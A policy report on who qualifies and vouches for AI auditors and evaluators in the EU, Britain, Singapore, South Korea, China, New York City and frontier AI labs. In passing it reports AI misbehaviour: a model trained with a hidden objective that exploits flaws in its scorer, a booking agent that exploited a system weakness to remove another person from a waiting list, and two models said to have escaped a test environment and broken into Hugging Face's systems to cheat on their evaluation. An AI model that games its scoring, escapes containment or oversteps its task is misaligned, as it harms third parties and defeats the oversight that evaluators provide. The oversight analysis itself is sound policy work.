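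Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran an exercise much like this in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's internal parameters and training data. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate, but the result still suggests a problem with the AI Act, which lets a notified body look inside the model only as a last resort. If some faults are visible only from the inside, the body may not know it has a reason to request access.

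Government AI institutes have also tested models together. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI judge both scored the replies. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

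This exercise was useful preparation for a proficiency test but was not one itself, because it was meant to compare how the models behaved across languages and to improve the methods. To find out which institute scores replies badly, an organiser would have to give several institutes the same replies in the same language and compare their scores with an agreed answer. The organiser would first have to fix the unclear instructions, because otherwise a low score might mean only that an institute had read them differently.

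### Too few people who know both fields

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a new field without the established tools, metrics and expertise of financial or healthcare auditing. Accreditors' behaviour suggests that they are short of people too. UKAS publicly invited technical experts to help during its pilot, and ISO/IEC 42006 needed its temporary rule on team leaders because a certifier can't require three earlier audits of a kind that hardly anyone has done. None of this evidence shows how large the shortage is.

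The shortage is probably less serious for management-system audits than for tests of AI systems. A thousand AI producers with about 100 people each would need some 12,000 auditor days for their first audits. If each auditor spends 150 days a year on audits, 80 auditors could finish them in a year. Experienced information security auditors could retrain for much of this work. Learning to design a fair test for an X-ray classifier takes far longer. AI developers also want to hire people who can do that, and can presumably pay them more than most certifiers can.

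The timing makes this worse, because management-system certifiers and notified bodies will be looking for many of the same people at the same time. The temporary rule on team leaders appears to end within weeks of 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's requirements for biometric and other Annex III systems start to apply.

Teams that mix auditors and machine learning experts are the obvious answer, and ISO/IEC 42006 already allows them, but they work only if the members understand each other's work. An auditor who knows no machine learning has to rely on the expert for everything technical, and an expert who has never audited may accept a developer's explanation without asking for the records behind it. Working in pairs for a year or two would probably teach both more than another 24-hour course, though it would slow down the first assessments.

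Until there are more qualified testers, authorities can keep the scope of each designation narrow. A certifier with two people who can test image classifiers and nobody who can test a language model should get the code for images now and apply for the generative AI code after hiring someone qualified to test those systems.

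## How do countries outside the EU qualify AI evaluators?

Governments outside the EU have mostly either vetted AI evaluators or required companies to use them, but not both. Singapore accredits firms that test AI applications, though no company has to hire them. New York City requires employers to get independent audits of their hiring software, but it doesn't check the auditors' qualifications. Britain is still working out what an AI assessor should know, and South Korea supports voluntary certification. These arrangements cover AI in general, while most countries have separate rules for medical devices and other regulated products.

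### Britain starts with the individual assessor

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the UK government weighed three ways to improve outside assessment of AI, which it calls "assurance". It could certify or register individual assessors, certify their methods (such as a procedure for auditing bias), or rely on UKAS, the national accreditation body, to accredit firms. It put the individual assessors first.

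The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, and admitted that the quality of their services was unclear. It cited the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. It also said that no organisation accredited by UKAS offered a certificate in AI assurance. PECB's certificate for lead auditors has since filled part of that gap.

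The government decided not to start by accrediting firms because there were too few standards to accredit them against, and because assurance firms do such different work that general requirements would be hard to write. It also objected to certifying methods, which it considered slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average. The government also argued that a certificate could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and would discourage firms from improving the method afterwards.

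The point about missing standards is sound, but it also counts against certifying individuals. If nobody has agreed how to test a hiring tool, an examiner can't judge whether a candidate has tested one correctly. An exam can still cover statistics, law and interviewing, which is probably why the government expected personal certification to be useful sooner. The point about variety is weaker, because UKAS could accredit a firm for a specific task, such as measuring the error rates of image classifiers, instead of for "AI assurance" as a whole. Accreditors also check whether an assessor's employer is impartial, which a personal certificate can't show.

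The British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for AI, found that assessors of governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. This difference is a good argument for two certificates instead of one. Firms were training auditors themselves because relevant courses were expensive and taught little of practical use.

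In June 2026 the government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, for an initial period of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, the standards body and certifier BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies the effects of AI on society. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in that year:

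- a framework of the skills that assessors need
- a voluntary code of ethics, probably with a professional register
- a list of the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work abroad
- recommendations on how to build the profession

techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the first certificate will probably be for AI auditors. The consortium has until about June 2027, so as of December 2026 Britain had a plan for the profession but no government-backed way to join it.

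The register could be the most useful item on the list if the consortium gives it the power to remove people. Otherwise it will mainly be a directory. Some consortium members could gain from a framework that matches what they already sell, such as BCS's certificate in building AI ethically and BSI's audits. But they also know the work better than most civil servants do, so it is hard to leave them out. Publishing the reasons for each requirement would at least let competitors object.

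A second project, the new Centre for AI Measurement, deals with the missing methods. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which runs the centre, calls it a cornerstone of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund, to which the roadmap allocated £11 million. In September the centre asked companies, regulators and researchers what they can't currently test, and took replies until 9 October. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that somebody choosing an AI system needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies to their own setting. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* listed the opening event for 10 November. The centre may eventually do more for accreditation than the consortium will, because UKAS needs agreed methods to check laboratories against.

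### Singapore accredits testing firms

Singapore ran real tests before it accredited testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the telecoms and media regulator IMDA, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules for the applications and their testing. Each application had to contain at least one large language model or a model that also handles other media, such as images. It had to be in use or being prepared for use, which excluded demonstrations. An outside firm had to run technical tests rather than review the company's procedures, and the tests had to cover the whole application, not only the model inside it.

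Testing a whole application is harder than testing a model. The acceptable error rate depends on the use, since a made-up fact may be tolerable in an internal helpdesk but not in a hospital. An application also connects the model to databases and other software, so it can fail even if the model works well. The participants needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. A firm with good testing software but few experts would therefore struggle to do this work.

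The pilot was run partly to prepare for accreditation. Its permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). In May 2026 the foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, and on 14 October IMDA's chief executive named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports his warning that accreditation doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

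According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation compares each testing service that a firm claims to offer with published guidelines, such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also checks the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Firms that sell only testing products don't qualify. Firms pay no fees and must apply for renewal after 12 months.

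Singapore has worked around Britain's main objection, the lack of an international standard for these tests, by writing its own guidelines and limiting each accreditation to particular skills. This already gives a hospital some help in choosing a tester. But a testing firm can follow the starter kit faithfully and still miss a dangerous failure that the kit doesn't cover. The foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes.

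Guidelines can quickly fall behind new technology such as AI agents. IMDA published a separate starter kit for testing agents on the day it named the five firms. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had completed its task could have missed this, so the new kit also covers the tools an agent uses, the information it sees and the permissions it has. Anyone who wants an agent tested has reason to ask whether the firm's accreditation covers agents or only simpler applications.

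"Accreditation" also has a different meaning in Singapore. The national accreditation body is the Singapore Accreditation Council, which foreign accreditors recognise through Global ACI. The AI Verify Foundation runs its own programme, whose published criteria refer to Singapore's guidelines rather than the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Foreign accreditors therefore have no duty to recognise the Foundation's programme.

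The foundation also wants the testing market to grow, and introduces accredited firms to possible customers. This gives it a reason to be generous with new applicants, although it doesn't depend on their fees. Its description of the programme mentions no complaints procedure and no penalty for a bad test, so the main safeguard is the yearly renewal. The renewals due in October 2027 will show how strict the process is.

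### South Korea and China

South Korea's comprehensive AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act* by the International Trade Administration, the American agency that advises exporters. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the translation by KLRI, Korea's legislation research institute.

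Under that article, the government may support certification that organisations run voluntarily. Companies should try to have "high-impact" AI certified before providing it, but they don't have to succeed. High-impact AI includes systems that assess schoolchildren, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the Act. Government agencies should give priority to certified products when they want to use high-impact AI, which may persuade more companies to seek certification than the duty to try does.

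It is less clear who may certify AI systems. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, describes the Act as supporting "self-verification and certification by AI-related organisations". That would let industry bodies certify systems, but it doesn't establish who, if anyone, approves those bodies. The government has also said it will give companies a year's grace before fining them for breaking the Act, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A Korean company that skips certification will probably see an effect on its government sales before it faces any legal pressure.

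China's rules require companies to file many public generative AI services with the authorities and to submit a safety assessment for review. Technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 let the company do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It is unclear whether the authorities approve those firms or penalise them for poor work.

### New York City requires audits but doesn't vet auditors

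New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. An auditor counts as independent only if it has not helped to develop or use the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor, and has no financial interest in either. The city's rules don't require auditors to hold a qualification, pass an exam or be accredited.

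The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it recommends 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women for interview, which are selection rates of 30% and 20%. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.67, and repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as black women. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

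Anyone competent with a spreadsheet can do the calculations, which may explain why the city saw no need to accredit auditors. Choosing the data takes more judgement. For example, an employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, and their applicants may be very different from its own. The audit may then be a poor guide to how the tool will work for the jobs on offer, even if the calculations are correct.

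Few employers publish an audit under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some used no such tool and others could decide that the law didn't apply to them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by giving human managers the main say. Outsiders can't tell whether the managers actually decide or just approve the software's ranking.

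In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The audit reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential violations, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance website. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city, but the gap suggests that the department was missing most of what it should have found.

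Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city committed to adopting most of them. Accrediting the auditors wouldn't have solved the problem the Comptroller found, because the department often failed to notice problems with employers' compliance. Accreditation would matter more once employers publish audits regularly, since neither the student investigators' findings nor the Comptroller's figures show whether the auditors did their work well. If an auditor does poor work, the city can fine the employer, but the law has no penalty for the auditor.

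### The arrangements compared

The table shows the position in December 2026 for AI in general.

| Place | Who may evaluate | Who approves the evaluator | Is evaluation compulsory? | What happens to a bad evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Anyone | UKAS, for accredited certifiers of management systems; otherwise nobody | No | UKAS can withdraw an accreditation; other firms may lose customers |
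| Singapore | Anyone, including the five accredited firms | AI Verify Foundation, for the accredited firms | No | The foundation can refuse renewal after 12 months |
| South Korea | Organisations that run voluntary certification | Not established | No, but providers of high-impact AI should try to get certified | Not established |
| China | The provider or an outside firm | Not established | The assessment is, for services that must file; using an outside firm is not | Not established |
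| New York City | Any independent auditor | Nobody | Yes, for the hiring tools that the law covers | No penalty under Local Law 144; the employer can face a fine |

The EU is stricter than these places in some respects but not in all. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. In New York, its customers need an independent audit every year if the tool plays the main part in their decisions. In the EU, the AI Act will impose many more requirements on the tool from December 2027, but the company can do the assessment itself. Singapore's accreditation programme lets the company hire an accredited tester but doesn't require it to test the tool at all.

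### Does a test in one country count in another?

Certificates for management systems are the most easily accepted abroad, because members of Global ACI recognise each other's accreditations. A customer in Canada therefore has good reason to trust an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier. But BSI added an American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones, and presented it as an achievement at a time of growing demand. This suggests some customers still prefer local accreditation.

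Test results are harder to reuse. A New York audit calculates selection rates for American racial categories, so it would cover only a small part of what the AI Act requires of a hiring tool. A thorough test report from a Singaporean firm could be more useful. The provider could include it in its technical documentation, and if the system needs a notified body, that body could accept the tests instead of running its own. The body is not required to accept them, and it remains responsible for its verdict.

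A shared test method would help more than recognition of the tester alone. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI that covers benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If other countries adopt it, a European assessor could at least see whether a foreign laboratory had followed a familiar method. The two would still need to agree on the test data and on what result is good enough.

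A foreign body can issue certificates under the AI Act only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Article 39 also requires the body to satisfy Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Even then, the article provides only that such bodies "may" be authorised. It doesn't explain how to judge equivalence, so the agreement would have to settle that.

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including Japan, Australia and the United States. They cover specific product groups, such as telecoms equipment, and were written long before the AI Act. It is unclear whether any of them now covers assessments under the Act, so a Japanese laboratory qualified to test radios for the European market can't assume it may also certify face recognition systems.

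Without such an agreement, British notified bodies lost their power to issue certificates for EU product laws when Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, although their staff and laboratories were as good as before. The trade agreement between Britain and the EU didn't restore that power. BSI kept its European business by using a subsidiary in the Netherlands that the Dutch authorities could designate.

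A foreign certifier that wants to assess AI for the European market will probably have to set up a subsidiary in the EU. The subsidiary would need to satisfy Article 31, including the rule on permanent access to enough qualified staff, so it couldn't just forward every file to its parent company abroad. This makes the shortage of assessors worse, because a certifier with one good team may have to build a second one inside the EU.

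An agreement under Article 39 would avoid some of this duplication, but the EU would first have to trust how the other country vets its assessors. Britain has no system yet for vetting those who test AI applications, and Singapore's is two months old. South Korea would have to establish who may certify before anyone else could recognise its certifiers.

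## Who vouches for the evaluators of frontier AI models?

The companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models are mostly the ones who vouch for the evaluators. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has an established way to accredit the organisations that test these models. A developer normally picks its own external evaluator and decides whether that evaluator is good enough.

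Notified bodies have no role in assessing general-purpose models because the AI Act treats these models as components, not finished products. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a language model, a notified body may have certified the tool, but nobody issues a certificate or CE marking for the model. The model's developer has separate duties, which the Commission's AI Office enforces.

### The EU's code of practice

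The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act doesn't require outsiders to do any of this, and its documentation annex mentions "internal and/or external" adversarial testing.

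Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a company that has signed must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, as well as testing the model itself. The evaluators count as "adequately qualified" if they meet three conditions:

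- they have significant expertise in the risk and are skilled and experienced in evaluating models
- they have appropriate information security
- they have agreed to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to any

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help somebody make a dangerous virus. A group of virologists knows the subject but may never have tested a language model, while a cybersecurity firm may have tested models but know little about viruses. Neither meets the first condition alone, though a joint team might. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having developed a widely used evaluation method. These are more demanding than the one year of AI experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires of management-system auditors.

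None of the three conditions requires independence, for example by limiting shareholdings or fees. A notified body, by contrast, must meet detailed rules on ownership and consultancy.

The Code exempts a company from using an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model it can use for comparison. The second is when it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This case could well arise, since few organisations can test for biological risks. But a company that offers little time and poor access will also attract fewer evaluators, and could then claim the exemption.

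The company must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. After release, it must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model for research on its risks, including access to its written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Testers need that version because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that a determined user might later uncover.

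The company publishes the criteria for choosing these later evaluators. In a report on the model, it tells the AI Office why it chose the evaluators for the earlier tests, or why it used none. The AI Office can therefore question a poor choice, but it doesn't approve evaluators in advance or keep a list of qualified ones.

### The AI Office's own evaluators

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

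Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A notified body, by contrast, can look inside a model only as a last resort.

Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They would have struggled to cover every frontier model even in a quiet year, and evaluators now have to be able to contain models as well as test them. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation.

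The AI Office can get outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, split into lots for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Some may come from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

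These experts must meet a stricter test of independence than the Code's evaluators. Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, not only the company under examination. The Commission selects them, so in this case a public authority vouches for the evaluator. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used its new powers to evaluate a model.

### What the White House accord leaves open

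In the United States, the main arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks those controls, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

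The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

On 3 December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards,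 so the auditor may at first have no agreed controls to audit.

The January standards apply to the companies' controls, not to the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system.

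Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules for auditors under the accord, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and its author might gain from an audit requirement too. Desai and this author both have an obvious commercial interest, but the omission they describe is real.

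The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An auditor of internal controls might check that staff reviewed every alert from a monitoring system, while an evaluator of models might test whether the system raises an alert when a model starts hacking. A company could keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm for the first job, without learning whether the system detects hacking. Desai argues that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither qualifies someone to judge every aspect of an AI system.

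### Whom the companies have chosen

Two of the six had named evaluators before the December meeting. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz and OpenAI could both be right, because Altman's pledge went further than the accord.

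More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control, publish their methods and terms of access, and refuse any payment that depends on the findings. They also want each company to use several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree.

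| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Who decides that the evaluator qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In the risk and in evaluating models | Required, but not among the three qualification criteria | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office |
| Experts appointed by the AI Office | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | From every AI provider | The Commission |
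| White House accord | Not defined | Required but not defined | The developer |
| Anthropic's criteria | In assessing frontier models | No equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence | The developer |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Deep and relevant to the risk | No ownership by AI companies and no other significant business with them | Nobody; the letter is an appeal |

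The difference between the last two rows matters for Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies announced that each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, so it probably passes Anthropic's test. But the two also have a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. The signatories of the open letter might well count that partnership as other significant business.

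METR's first reports under the new access show that an evaluator selected by a company can report findings the company may not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

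The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, which is much better than removing the evidence without telling readers. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, and no outside body has checked that judgement.

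*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) had already questioned in October whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The METR reports partly answer that question. METR had deep access and was willing to disagree, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator and edited the evidence.

### State laws and California's verification bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators must disclose that, but the law does not require it to use any. New York's governor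 signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

A separate Californian bill, SB 813, would have the state designate private "independent verification organisations" to check developers against approved plans for reducing risk. In the early 2025 version, a developer that passed would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. The scheme resembles the EU's system of notified bodies, except that developers would volunteer for the check in return for legal protection.

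That reward would make the state's choice of verifiers very important. A lenient verifier would give the public a worthless certificate and make it harder for victims to sue. SB 813 did not become law in 2025, and its progress since then is unclear. It is also unclear whether any other state has passed a law requiring audits of frontier models.

### A plan for accredited auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for vetting evaluators. Auditors would check developers' safety and security claims and examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

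The paper divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence the result deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

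Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might try to get past the safeguards in the version it receives and read the developer's test results. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the staff who maintain the safeguards and compare their answers with internal records. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would have to rule out that the developer had prepared a safer version specially for the test.

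Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The group regards an earlier METR review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits, so in January 2026 the baseline was about the highest level anyone had reached.

They want auditors to have much more than a login to the model. Depending on the level, auditors would see the model's internal workings, the training process, records of the company's computing use and minutes of its safety decisions, and would interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. The audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for instance after a major update.

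Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions to vouch for the auditors. The first is an accreditation programme, set up by the evaluation field, with several tiers and "specialty endorsements". An organisation could hold an endorsement for cybersecurity without claiming expertise in biology. The EU's codes for notified bodies work similarly, but are sorted by product and technology rather than by danger.

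The second is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies. The AI version would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Private organisations would do the audits because, according to the paper, most governments can't hire enough specialists or adapt fast enough.

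An oversight body of this kind could help with the problem in METR's October report by reading the full version under a duty of confidentiality and telling the public whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions. Accreditation alone could not do that, since it would show only that METR was generally competent.

The paper's contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organizations could all gain from a larger market for audits, but a strict oversight body would also have the power to bar some of them from that market.

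Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a different approach, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. If the developers controlled such a body, they would in effect be vouching for one another's examiners.

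### Making outside evaluation compulsory

Anthropic let evaluators in after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to do so in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both that promise and the White House accord are voluntary, so neither can require another developer to let evaluators in. A law could, and it would burden Anthropic less than a competitor that has not yet let them in.

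But the choice of evaluator would matter more if every developer had to have one on site. Those that don't want one would look for the firm least likely to cause them trouble, unless someone else decided which firms qualify.

### Accredit now, or wait?

People who want to delay accreditation argue that nobody yet knows how to evaluate frontier models well enough to write rules for it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Events of the past year support this argument. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read the replies, and assessments were one-off. By October 2026, METR had a team with access like an employee's. An accreditor that had based detailed requirements on 2025 practice would have had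 to start again within ten months.

The new practice isn't settled either. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In its October assessment, METR found that much of the evidence it later had to leave out had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. An accreditor can hardly judge another evaluator's conclusion to be wrong if the people with the best access can't agree on what the evidence means.

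The second worry is that accreditation would favour large firms. An applicant needs documented procedures, staff records and time for the accreditor's visits, which would take up a far larger share of a ten-person non-profit's budget than of Accenture's. Most of the certifiers known to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits were established long before they turned to AI. The small organisations that developed many of the methods for testing frontier models could lose work to companies better equipped to handle the paperwork.

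Singapore's free, skill-by-skill programme suggests that this isn't inevitable, since it accredited specialist firms alongside PwC. But there are only five of these firms, and they test applications rather than frontier models, so the example shows only that small firms can win accreditation from a programme designed with them in mind.

An accreditor would also have to decide whom to leave out, and that decision could become political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. A government that disliked the movement could use accreditation to exclude competent evaluators who are critical. Developers can exclude critics too, so leaving the choice to them doesn't remove this danger.

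The best argument for accrediting evaluators now is the timetable. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, under an accord that doesn't define "auditor". METR has a reputation to protect and has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access, but it can't audit everybody. A company that wants a report with no awkward findings could hire an unknown firm just before the deadline, and customers and regulators would have no easy way to tell that firm's work from METR's.

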